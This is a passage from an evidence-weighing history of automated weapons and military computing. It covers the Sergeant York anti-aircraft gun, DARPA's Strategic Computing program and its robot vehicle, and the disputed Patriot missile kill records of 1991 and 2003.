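A similar accusation followed the 1985 tests. Stars and Stripes' *Problems with antiaircraft gun reported* (1985) quotes Denny Smith, a congressman who had long opposed the gun and had watched tapes of the tests. He said the Army had blown up drones to make misses look like hits. The Army replied that it had destroyed them because they had left the safety zone. Testers do destroy stray drones for that reason, so the explosions alone don't prove that the Army faked hits.

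### The visiting dignitaries and the latrine fan

In another well-known story, the gun swung its barrels toward a reviewing stand and sent senior officers running for cover. Adam's *The Sergeant York gun* (1987), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, says the original reports dated the incident to 4 February 1982 and uses it as an example of stories that are "not necessarily true." Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All* places it at least two years later, adds congressmen to the audience and reports several minor injuries, but names no source. Neither Connor's testimony nor GAO's 1986 report mentions the incident, so it remains hearsay.

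However, there is good evidence for the behavior behind the story. Babbitt and colleagues found that crews in the 1985 tests usually avoided the automatic setting because of the turret's "sudden and hazardous" swings. Army evaluators also listed the lack of a warning sound as a serious fault, since the driver's head might be sticking out when the turret turned.

Somewhat better evidence supports the story that the radar once mistook a latrine fan for a target. Washington Monthly credits the story to Michael Duffy, a reporter for Defense Week. Ford officials reportedly phoned to ask him to call it a "building fan" or "exhaust fan," which they would be unlikely to do if nothing had happened. The mistake is plausible because the radar did search for spinning helicopter blades. The claim in the Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser* that the gun "presumably" blew the fan to bits was a guess.

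### Passing the specifications and failing the mission

The best evidence comes from two sets of tests that ended in 1985. From December 1984 to May 1985 the Army ran a specification test, and the gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or about 87 percent. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. They included problems with the reliability of the system that powered and moved the gun, and with the gun's ability to survive certain countermeasures and identify some incoming objects.

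From April to June, soldiers in an Army operational test used the gun to defend a friendly force against aircraft flown by pilots playing the role of Russian forces. This was the first attempt to assess the gun in realistic battle conditions, and it came more than three years after the Army first asked for a production decision.

| Measure | Test | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures, power and actuation system | Specification | 260 | 36 |
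| Hours between failures, whole gun | Specification | 37 | 21 |
| Share of time available for use | Operational | 90 percent | 64 percent at best |
| Average repair time | Operational | 30 minutes to 1 hour, depending on who repaired it | 2 hours |

The 64 percent figure left out time spent waiting for supplies and paperwork. Army testers estimated that the gun would have been available only 33 percent of the time with those delays included.

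The independent test office, which Congress had created two years earlier, concluded that the gun was ineffective in its mission and unsuitable for combat. Jack Krings, the office's director, told Time that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces."

The specification test checked features one at a time, but the force needed them all at once. The 141 successes counted for little when the failures involved finding targets and staying in working order. A gun that aims accurately cannot protect anyone while it is out of service for lack of a spare part or while its radar is searching a hillside for a helicopter.

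Ford's warranty had the same limitation. It was unusually generous in requiring Ford to correct even design faults at its own expense, but it applied only if the gun fell short of the contract's specifications. It did not cover failure in the operational test.

Crews also didn't use the gun as its designers had intended. Babbitt and colleagues analyzed 271 engagements from the operational test in which a crew member pulled the trigger. Crews used the fully automatic setting in only three of them, firing an average of 6.7 seconds after the target appeared, against a requirement of about seven seconds. When crews selected a target on the radar display themselves, they took 19.8 seconds on average, and only three of 155 such engagements met the requirement.

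Three engagements are too few to prove that the automatic setting worked well, and Babbitt and colleagues left out attempts that never led to firing. But the difference suggests that much of the gun's promised speed depended on a setting that soldiers did not trust. Even at other settings, the computer sometimes switched targets on its own while the gunner was firing.

### The Army's reading of the same test

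Before the operational test, the Army decided it would consider the gun effective if friendly losses to air attack were 27 to 36 percent lower than with the Vulcan. The test included 51 valid half-hour trials. Three Army groups evaluated the results, and their conclusions became more favorable over the summer.

The Combat Developments Experimentation Center in California worried that 51 trials were too few and that conditions varied too much between them. It gave more weight to the gun's roughly 1,200 opportunities to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's Operational Test and Evaluation Agency kept the original criterion but dropped trials in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat. It concluded that the gun had met the criterion, but acknowledged the criterion's limits. Dropping those trials is defensible, since a gun cannot protect anyone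 from an aircraft that poses no danger, but it shrank an already small sample.

On 22 August the Army Secretary's office produced the official Army position, which was that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan but still had some faults to correct. The office did not mention the criterion's limits. The Pentagon disputed GAO's suggestion that the assessment had become more favorable as it moved up the hierarchy, saying that the center's report was an early look at incomplete data and that the final team had more and better results. That could explain some of the change, but the independent test office reviewed the same data as the Army and reached a negative conclusion.

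The Army and the test office agreed on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Both thought the gun was better than the Vulcan, which it would replace, although they differed over how much. Both also found it ineffective against helicopters hovering at long range. The Army mainly compared the two guns, while the test office asked whether the force survived.

The Army had a reasonable complaint about those helicopters. Its gun could shoot about four kilometers, but reports from the war in Afghanistan had described a Soviet helicopter that could hover six kilometers away and fire guided missiles. James Ambrose, the Army's under secretary and a former Ford Aerospace vice president, said the Army had pointed this out. The Army had also argued that Soviet pilots would rarely hit anything from that distance in the hills and clouds of Europe. Pentagon officials overruled the Army, and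 in the test the helicopters hovered out of range and destroyed much of the force.

This objection doesn't excuse the gun's poor reliability or slow engagements. It also doesn't explain why the Army continued, since reports from Afghanistan had begun to change the Pentagon's idea of the threat before Ford won the contract. Lieutenant General James Maloney, who headed the program, told a Washington Monthly writer around 1982 that the gun would naturally miss an airplane that dodged. The Army answered that helicopters would be the gun's main target, but it was also poorly suited to hitting distant helicopters.

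### Optimism or accepted risk

GAO blamed the buying strategy for "an atmosphere of unwarranted optimism." Only a few officials followed the early development closely, and they were determined to keep to the schedule and confident because the gun used proven parts. Wider scrutiny might have exposed the problems sooner. The secrecy also delayed the program. Budget officials cut the first year's production partly because they knew too little about the gun, and the cut added about 17 months to the schedule.

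The Pentagon largely agreed with GAO's findings but replied that it had made "a conscious decision," with the knowledge of Congress, to accept recognized risks. There is evidence for this, as the project manager had warned in May 1978 that the strategy might not produce enough information to justify the program's funding.

Officials can know that a risk exists and still badly underestimate it. When GAO urged a delay, the Pentagon answered that the technical risks were too small to justify one, but it had too few realistic tests to support that judgment. Some of what Congress knew came from documents like the data sheet on the durability test.

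The Army's strategy of using proven parts on a fast schedule cannot fully explain the Sergeant York's failure, because a similar strategy had the Multiple Launch Rocket System ready in just over six years, only four months late. But the rocket launcher did not have to find individual targets or hit moving ones, and the Army scheduled another operational test before full production. The strategy seems to have been reasonable for a fairly simple weapon but not for one that had to recognize targets.

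### The cancellation

Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger had stopped further production in September 1984 until the new tests were finished. Congress agreed to provide more money only if he certified that the gun met its contract specifications. This condition was odd because Ford could eventually have satisfied it by correcting all 22 failures, even if the gun still did not protect troops.

On 27 August 1985 Weinberger canceled the program, after the Army had received 64 of the 614 guns. His reason, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe*, was that the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons and was "not worth the additional cost." He said the program had cost about $1.8 billion and that canceling it would save $3 billion.

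Army leaders had advised him five days earlier to finish 263 guns. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986), they estimated that this would cost another $200 million, close to what the government expected to pay contractors for stopping. Ford's suppliers had already made many of the parts, including 200 radars. Given those figures, the Army's advice made sense if the guns were worth having. Maloney thought they were, even with the later cost of training, spare parts and support. The operational test makes that hard to accept, because the Army itself estimated that only about 87 of the 263 guns would have been ready for use at any given time.

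## DARPA's Strategic Computing program and its robot vehicle, 1983–1993

In October 1983, while the Army was still struggling with the Sergeant York, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published a plan for a vehicle that would use a camera to view the ground and drive itself across open country. DARPA pays universities and companies for research that the armed services are unlikely to take up themselves. The vehicle was part of Strategic Computing, a program on which DARPA spent about $1 billion of new money between 1983 and 1993, hoping to produce machine intelligence. The vehicle was more ambitious than the sensors in Laos or the Sergeant York because it was meant to be autonomous.

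### Kahn's plan and Cooper's

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the program. DARPA commissioned the history and then stopped paying for it, and Roland and Shiman never saw all the records they asked for.

The idea for Strategic Computing came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and thought tight budgets had left much good research undone. In September 1982 he proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years on microchips, faster computers and artificial intelligence. He was sure that military uses would follow, but he thought nobody could predict what they would be or when they would arrive. He liked to compare demands for such forecasts to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out.

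Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, agreed the research was worth funding but doubted Congress would pay for it in that form. He wanted named products with dates, so outsiders could measure progress. Congressional staff and members had told him privately that he could get the money if he brought a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Kahn and his colleagues thought Cooper, who had run a NASA center, was treating research like the Moon landing, where engineers knew from the start roughly what they had to build.

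Kahn's next draft, in May 1983, included military applications but gave them only $130.5 million of the $689 million planned for the first phase. Cooper was still dissatisfied. When Kahn went into the hospital that September, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, rewrite the plan. Kahn had expected better chips to lead to better computers, then to artificial intelligence, and finally to applications. In Conway's version the applications came first and determined what the researchers had to produce. They were the Autonomous Land Vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant called the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, and a battle management system for the Navy. Kahn agreed to supply a timetable, based on estimates from experts around the country, on condition that the plan carried no author's name.

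The new plan had a practical flaw that Kahn's objection did not quite cover. DARPA started the applications at about the same time as the research they depended on, so the companies building them had to begin with equipment they could already buy and hope to replace it later.

### Selling the program with Japan

In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers for artificial intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take over another American invention. The warning alarmed Congress. When Cooper asked for $50 million for the program's first year, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee urged him to spend much more.

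Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and come back thinking that the Japanese were far behind the United States and were pursuing the wrong technical approach. They still presented Japan as a threat when they asked Congress to fund the program. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper said later, adding that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. Congress approved the program partly because of this supposed threat, and President Reagan signed the funding bill on 8 December 1983.

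### The doubters

The best-informed dissent came too late to affect the program. Cooper and his superior in the Pentagon had asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study military uses of the new computers. The board endorsed the program in a December 1984 report, a year after Congress had funded it, but two members disagreed in part. Frederick Brooks had led the software work on IBM's System/360, one of the most important computers of the 1960s, and Robert Everett ran MITRE, a company that designed military systems. Both doubted that artificial intelligence was as ready as the plan assumed. Brooks feared that talented young scientists would "beat fruitlessly on unripe real problems."

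Severo Ornstein and his co-authors were harsher in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They blamed the plan on "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate" (quoted in Salisbury 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*). Ornstein belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that feared computer errors could start a nuclear war and objected to "killer robots." Pentagon officials could easily discount a critic with those politics, and Roland and Shiman think the group's opposition raised the program's standing there. But Brooks and Everett, who did not share the group's objections to military computing, reached much the same technical conclusion.

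Many other researchers doubted the claims but said little, because the money did not come out of anyone's existing budget. They seem to have regarded the exaggeration as DARPA's problem.

### What the vehicle needed

Kahn had proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have faced no obstacles or terrain. The Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation, so DARPA chose a land vehicle instead, a much harder problem. The plan's example was a scout that could travel 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, choose its own route, recognize landmarks, dodge obstacles and report what it saw.

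| Requirement | Planned for the vehicle | Typical in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed for vision | 10–100 billion instructions a second | 30–40 million |
| Rules in the planning software | about 6,500 | about 2,000 |
| Rules applied each second | 7,000 | 50–100 |

The vision system alone needed roughly a thousand times more computing power than was then available (250 to 3,300 times, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares). The computers also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

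Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager in charge of the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable and found their answers far too cautious. "I took those numbers," he recalled, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." After the researchers objected strenuously, Kelly settled for a schedule he thought too easy, though they still considered it too hard. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, called the schedule "a real stretch."

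Kelly set the targets high because he believed that pressure from the vehicle project would make the researchers work faster. But the program also used the same dates as forecasts, and targets meant to push people are poor predictions of what they will achieve.

In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. Proposal writers did not always pay much attention to how the vehicle would work. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro (2008) recalls that his firm called him in at the last minute to improve a 300-page proposal that covered the problem, the company and the management plan but left out the technical approach.

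### The runs of 1985

Late in 1984 DARPA added a demonstration for the following May, six months before the first one it had planned. Martin Marietta built an eight-wheeled vehicle about ten feet high, mostly from parts it could buy. A color video camera on the front photographed the road. One program found the edges of the road in each picture and calculated points along its center. A second compared those points with the ones from earlier pictures and, if they looked wrong, generated a path from stored data instead. A third steered the vehicle along the path. The vehicle was allowed to drive up to a quarter of the distance without relying on the camera.

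In May 1985 the program's robot vehicle drove 1,016 meters along a fairly straight paved road at its builder's test site near Denver. The drive took 1,060 seconds, and the camera guided the vehicle for 870 of those meters. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before, but it was only about 3.5 kilometers an hour, a slow walk.

The November run was harder. The vehicle had to travel at up to 10 kilometers an hour on the straight sections, take a sharp curve at 3 kilometers an hour, stop at a T-intersection, turn around and drive back, without relying on invented paths. Engineers added a laser that measured distances and gave the computer a map of the road. The vehicle passed, although it often behaved erratically. Its software had grown to at least 25,000 lines running on ten processors.

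Both runs demonstrated that a computer could follow a road by sight, which was a real achievement in 1985. They were weak evidence that it could follow a different road, and no evidence that it could drive across open country.

### Shadows and deadlines

The vision system's results varied from month to month and sometimes from one test to the next. It could distinguish pavement from the dirt beside it, but not when heavy vehicles had tracked dirt onto the road. Tree shadows, fresh patches of asphalt, and the glitter of low fall sun on polished pebbles in the asphalt also caused problems.

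The engineers also found that they needed a different program for each set of conditions. Maryland's first one worked in the laboratory, but on the road it sometimes calculated that the pavement had folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat and worked only where that was nearly true. A third program could handle hills but not curves. A fourth could handle curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

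The schedule left little time to find out why the programs were so fragile, which a proper solution would have required. Kelly invited reporters to watch the vehicle, and DARPA added an annual review to the yearly demonstration. Preparations for the June 1986 run began the previous December, and in the last two months the team carried out more than 400 tests. The team wore out the vehicle's engine, but Roland and Shiman's report that it had covered 100,000 miles by April 1986 is hard to believe, since at 10 kilometers an hour that would take almost two years of nonstop driving.

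Martin Marietta increasingly built only what the next milestone required. One subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked on roads but could not be tested in a parking lot. University researchers, who were supposed to use the vehicle to try out new ideas, could rarely get time on it. The Good Science Project, an organization that studies how governments fund research, describes the result as "demo or die." The company's caution was reasonable from its point of view, because a public failure could have damaged the whole program.

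Shapiro worked on route planning for one of the contractors. One of his programs kept sending the vehicle on long detours to reach a road, and he told the sponsor that they had just spent $200,000 to learn that "roads are a good idea." While he was writing a later program, one of his bosses told him to make it "more AI-like" and another wanted more of an engineering approach. He says DARPA was having the same argument.

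The vehicle improved. In the summer of 1987 it drove across country on a route it had planned itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and steep slopes. That November it averaged 14 kilometers an hour on the test road, with a top speed of 20 kilometers an hour, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 kilometers an hour. It had passed every formal demonstration, so Kelly could argue that the researchers had been too cautious. But the milestones mainly measured speed and distance on a road the engineers knew well, while the researchers doubted whether the vision system could cope with the world in general.

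The day after the November run, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised the company's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven," because its engineers spent their time looking for existing techniques to use in the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones, and in April 1988 it canceled the project. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. The Army had never asked for a robot scout, and one officer complained that the vehicle was useless because it was big, slow and white. The Good Science Project thinks DARPA might have continued the project if the Army had wanted the vehicle.

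### The fleet planner and the Pilot's Associate

The Navy's battle management system did much better. One part of it, at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii, tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped assign them. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. From 1986, Navy officers tested it in a room near the headquarters, using the same live reports as the staff, and the developers fixed the problems they complained about. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes work that took the staff about 15 hours.

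That was closer to an operational test than anything the land vehicle went through, because the eventual users did their actual work with the system on real data. The figure measures only speed, and the developers had finished just one of the five expert systems they planned for the headquarters. The task was also easier for a computer, because information about ships arrived as words and numbers and the software did not have to interpret images.

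The Pilot's Associate fell between the two. Five expert systems would monitor the aircraft's condition, judge threats, suggest tactics, revise the mission plan and communicate with the pilot. In March 1988 a version built by Lockheed dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised the pilot on evading an attack, all in a simulated cockpit. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes.

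The Air Force was not worried, because the planners had expected faster computers to arrive by about 1990. That was a sensible assumption, and the project's worst problems were elsewhere. The separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, which Lockheed partly solved by having the software infer what the pilot was trying to do. But the system could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would put the aircraft. The project ended around 1991 without putting a working system into a cockpit. Two of its Air Force managers wrote that year that it had "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design."

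### Early or wrong

*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, argues that many of the program's goals were premature. Carnegie Mellon's robot vehicle allows a partial test of this view, since DARPA paid for it over the same years and its builders worked on the same problem without public deadlines.

Ohlander arranged the funding because he expected Martin Marietta to be too busy with demonstrations to try risky ideas. He also wanted to see what a university could do with much less money. Carnegie Mellon offered to build two vehicles for less than $1.2 million, though budget cuts reduced the order to one. The university called it Navlab, short for "navigation laboratory." It was a Chevrolet van that carried both the computers and the graduate students, so the students could fix mistakes on the spot. In its first tests it moved at 10 centimeters a second.

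A graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, made the breakthrough with ALVINN, a system he described in a 1988 paper. It used a neural network, a program that adjusts itself on examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Pomerleau trained it on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads until it could choose a steering direction from the picture alone. By 1990 it was ready to steer on the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 Pomerleau and another student took a later Navlab from Washington to San Diego, with the computer steering 98 percent of the way.

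Within a few years of the cancellation, a computer could steer a vehicle by sight on ordinary highways, which is good evidence that DARPA was right about the goal. But Cooper had sold the program on specific dates, and those dates were too early. Kahn had told him that the dates could not be known.

Carnegie Mellon's success also came from a method that the leaders of Strategic Computing had discounted. They had assumed that much faster computers would make existing approaches to vision work, and those computers more or less arrived. By 1988 the Connection Machine, which DARPA had helped fund, could sustain 2 to 10 billion calculations a second on large problems, although it was far too big for the vehicle. Computer vision still fell further short of its goals than any other part of the AI research. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, thought that AI needed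 new ideas more than money. He compared the existing approach to trying to row to the Moon, however many oarsmen one hired. He was too pessimistic about some of the AI research, since the program's work on speech recognition met its original targets.

Some insiders blame budget cuts for the program's disappointing results. In 1986 DARPA reduced the money for new computer designs from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. The cuts probably slowed the program, but the land vehicle's trouble with light and road surfaces had begun in 1985, before they took effect.

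The Good Science Project defends the land vehicle, arguing that it forced researchers to test their ideas outdoors and that DARPA quickly shifted its support to Carnegie Mellon when Martin Marietta did poorly. Roland and Shiman think the vehicle held research back by using up money and discouraging risk. Judging by Navlab, Cooper seems to have been right to give researchers a real machine to work on, and the trouble seems to have come from the public schedule he attached to it. Navlab is an imperfect comparison, though, because Carnegie Mellon already had experience with robot vehicles and its laboratories cooperated unusually well.

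Even Navlab did not do what the 1983 plan described. Its famous drives were on highways, not the rough country that DARPA returned to with its Grand Challenge races in the 2000s. In 1991 the Carnegie Mellon researchers still thought no single vision system could handle every kind of road. On the 1995 trip, the computer failed at night on a stretch of new asphalt in Kansas that had no painted lines.

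## Patriot missiles in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main surface-to-air missile system. Unlike the Sergeant York, it was used in combat, in both American wars against Iraq. Both systems are automated rather than autonomous, but in its automatic mode the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. In 1991 American officials said, with little evidence, that it had destroyed almost every Iraqi missile it engaged. In 2003 it probably did destroy every missile it engaged, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

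### How the computer recorded a kill

The Patriot was designed to shoot down aircraft, and in the late 1980s the Army adapted it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had only three PAC-2 interceptors, the new model built for that purpose. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO's testimony to a House committee, reports that the Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, updated the software in less than a week and had about 600 of the interceptors in the region by the end of January 1991. The software needed updating because Iraqi engineers had lengthened the Soviet Scud missile to extend its range, which also made it faster. The modified Scud usually broke up on the way down, so the Patriot's radar had to pick out the warhead at the front of a stream of debris.

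*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by physicists whom the American Physical Society had asked to look into the evidence, describes how a Patriot battery recorded a "probable kill." The ground radar tracked both the Scud and the interceptor, and the computer steered the interceptor head-on along the Scud's path. As the interceptor got close, a small radar in its fuse searched for the target. If the radar found something, the interceptor exploded, throwing out heavy metal fragments that could destroy a warhead within about 5 to 10 meters. If it found nothing in the time allowed, the interceptor blew itself up. Either explosion cut off the interceptor's radio signal. If the signal stopped when the computer expected the fuse to go off, a symbol appeared on the operator's panel and the system recorded a "probable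 kill."

Nothing in this sequence checked what had happened to the Scud. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a study for Congress, explains that the signal showed only that the interceptor had exploded near an object the computer was tracking, which could be a fuel tank. The Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the required distance from the warhead. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the interceptor's fragments to shotgun pellets, which spread out so quickly that a miss of 30 meters is one-ninth as likely to do damage as a miss of 10 meters. By the same arithmetic, an explosion at six times the required distance has about one thirty-sixth of the intended chance of doing damage.

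On the first day Patriots were fired in Israel, the batteries reported hits on Scuds that then exploded on the ground. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, based on a 1992 investigation, found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched in the war, or about 71 missiles, were fired at debris or false targets. (Davis counted 159 launches.) Two others launched unintentionally in Saudi Arabia on 19 January.

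Better records could have corrected the computer's count, but the Army did not routinely connect data recorders to the control stations, apparently because it feared they would cause malfunctions. Operators could press a button to print what the radar was tracking, but rarely did so under attack.

### The falling success rate

During the war, officials repeated the crews' reports almost at once. On 20 January a military spokesman in Riyadh said Patriots had shot down nine of ten Scuds, including all four aimed at that city. Reporters told him they had just seen a crater about ten feet deep beside a building with its back blown out, but he had no report of any damage. Other briefers warned that their information was preliminary. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the war, once put the record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush put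 it at 41 out of 42. The House committee thought both men probably did not know the claims were false.

The Army's own figures then fell for more than a year.

| Date | Official figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | 33 of 33; 41 of 42 | Scuds that crews reported intercepting |
| March 1991 | 96 percent | Overall success |
| May 1991 | 69 percent | Overall success |
| December 1991 | Over 80 percent in Saudi Arabia, over 50 percent in Israel | Successful engagements, including Scuds knocked off course |
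| April 1992 | 70 percent in Saudi Arabia, 40 percent in Israel, 59 percent overall | The same, after a new analysis |
| April 1992 | 52 percent | Probably only warheads destroyed |
| April 1992 | 25 percent | Warheads destroyed, with high confidence |

Published accounts of this decline differ, mostly because they count different things. The House Committee on Government Operations lists 100, 96, 80, 70, 52 and 25 percent, while Sullivan and colleagues list 96, 69 and 59 percent. The committee's 80 percent is apparently the figure for Saudi Arabia alone, and its 70 percent is the corresponding overall rate.

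The Army's last two overall figures, 59 and 52 percent, are also compatible. Patriots engaged about 28 Scuds over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. Success rates of 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel give about 26 successes out of 44, or 59 percent. The Army included a few "mission kills" in its successes, in which the Scud landed outside the defended area or exploded only weakly. If there were three of these, Patriots destroyed 23 warheads, or 52 percent.

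All of these rates covered only Scuds that Patriots had fired at, so they left out the few cases in which a system failure kept a battery from firing. The worst of these was probably at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where a Scud caused heavy American casualties. Ding (2024) cites a February 1992 GAO report that attributed the failure to a software problem.

### Who kept the score

Most of the people who judged the Patriot's performance worked for the program. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, nine officials from the Patriot Program Office and related Army offices carried out the evaluation with Raytheon employees. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis, and three to nine Raytheon employees worked on it at a time. Sullivan and colleagues describe Raytheon's role as technical support and say that Army officials gave the official scores.

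Asking Raytheon for help was sensible, because its engineers knew the system best, and there is no evidence that they changed a score. But the Army and the company both benefited from a high number, and nobody without a stake in the Patriot had to agree to it. The truck counts in Laos had a similar weakness.

The evidence was also poor. Davis found that one main source was a spreadsheet an Army office had compiled from telephone calls. In several entries, crews claimed more warhead kills than Iraq had launched missiles. The officer responsible said he had kept the spreadsheet only to follow events, not as an analysis. The other was a draft report on ground damage by a single engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached the craters days or weeks after the impacts, often after they had been filled in. The draft covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements, and its picture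 of a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

The Army took the lack of reported damage on the ground as proof that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. That is reasonable in a city, where people notice explosions, but Hildreth found that in about 20 percent of the claimed kills the warhead might have come down in open or thinly populated country. Some Scuds that no Patriot had fired at also failed to explode properly, and an observer told Hildreth that some warheads contained only concrete.

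Major General Jay Garner told the committee that the Army had collected the best data it could while fighting a war rather than running a test range. That explains the gaps in the data, but not why the Army filled so many of them in the Patriot's favor. The program office recognized some of the problems, dropped the spreadsheet, and sent a team to Israel, where officials had reached much lower estimates. Moshe Arens, Israel's defense minister during the war, later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

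The best-known low figure, 9 percent, comes from GAO's September 1992 report *Operation Desert Storm*. GAO examined the roughly 11 engagements, 25 percent of the total, in which the Army had high confidence of a kill. It found strong evidence, such as holes in a recovered warhead or radar data showing debris after the explosion, in only about four, or 9 percent of all 44 engagements. The evidence for the rest was weaker, such as radar tracks showing that a Patriot had come close.

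The 9 percent measures how often good evidence of a kill survived, not how often Patriots succeeded. The true rate could be higher, since a Patriot could have destroyed a warhead that nobody recovered. It could also be lower, because the House committee had doubts about even those few cases. GAO put its conclusion in the report's subtitle: "Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed."

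### The television pictures

Television crews had filmed many of the engagements, and Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis used the tapes to test the Army's claims. A television camera took 30 pictures a second, and a Scud could move up to 70 meters between pictures. The flash of a Patriot's explosion stayed almost still for 10 to 15 pictures, so it marked where the interceptor had gone off. Postol and Lewis measured the gap between the flash and the Scud in the first picture that showed both. They called an engagement a clear miss only if the gap was at least three times the distance the Scud covered between pictures.

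In 1992 Postol counted 31 attempted interceptions on the tapes. Twenty-four were clear misses, and in the other seven the flash covered the Scud. He thought two or three of those seven were hits, but he saw no sign that any had destroyed a warhead.

Peter Zimmerman, of the think tank CSIS, and Charles Zraket, a former president of MITRE, defended the Patriot before the committee with charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared. Zimmerman argued that a Scud always moves on before the camera records the flash, so a successful interception looks like a late one. Zraket thought damage on the ground was better evidence. A Scud warhead that exploded in a city would demolish buildings, and more than 30 Scuds had come down in inhabited parts of each country without such destruction.

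GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) also concluded that the tapes could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed. The experts GAO consulted, some from the Army and industry, said that the pictures did not show depth, the cameras were too slow, and the networks might have spliced different engagements together. GAO did no technical review of the tapes itself, and it set out to answer only the narrow question of whether they proved that Patriots had hit no Scuds. Postol was not claiming that, since he counted two or three hits.

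Sullivan and colleagues examined the technical objections and found them "largely wanting." Zimmerman was right about the delay, but it can account for an error of only about one picture, and the clear misses were much larger. The lack of depth can make a miss look like a hit when one object passes behind the other, but it cannot make two objects that are close together look far apart. The flashes also looked much bigger on television than the real explosions, so they were more likely to cover the Scud and count as possible kills. The splicing objection is harder to dismiss, although Postol and Lewis used uncut tapes where they could get them.

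The tapes are good evidence that many Patriots missed by a wide margin, but they cannot establish how many warheads the others destroyed. When a Patriot's flash covered the Scud on the tape, the Patriot might have destroyed it or missed by 50 meters. The analysis covered 27 to 29 of the 44 engagements, and the flash and the Scud appeared together in only 15 to 17 of those. Sullivan and colleagues could not compare these results with the Army's case by case because the Army's scores were classified.

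Zraket's argument is weaker than it first appears, because dud or concrete warheads could partly explain the lack of destruction. Postol also found that ground damage in Israel was greater after the Patriots arrived than before. The increase was not statistically significant, but it is hard to reconcile with a system that stopped 96 percent of the Scuds.

### The Tornado

By 2003 the Army had improved the Patriot considerably. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that during the invasion of Iraq the Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. Other sensors confirmed eight of the kills, which gave the Army the independent evidence it had lacked in 1991, and the ninth kill was probable. These missiles were easier targets than those of 1991 because they were fairly slow and did not break up in flight. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report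 Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, Iraq fired at least 14 others that Patriots did not engage, and the Army gave no official explanation for nine of them. Even so, the missile defense was good, and an Army colonel wrote that critics of the Patriot's lethality should be "forever silenced."

Patriot crews had no orders to shoot down aircraft in 2003, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer identified missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq had, and the Tornado met those criteria when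 it began to descend.

The operators could not see an airplane. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station showed the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. The icon that night represented an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew.

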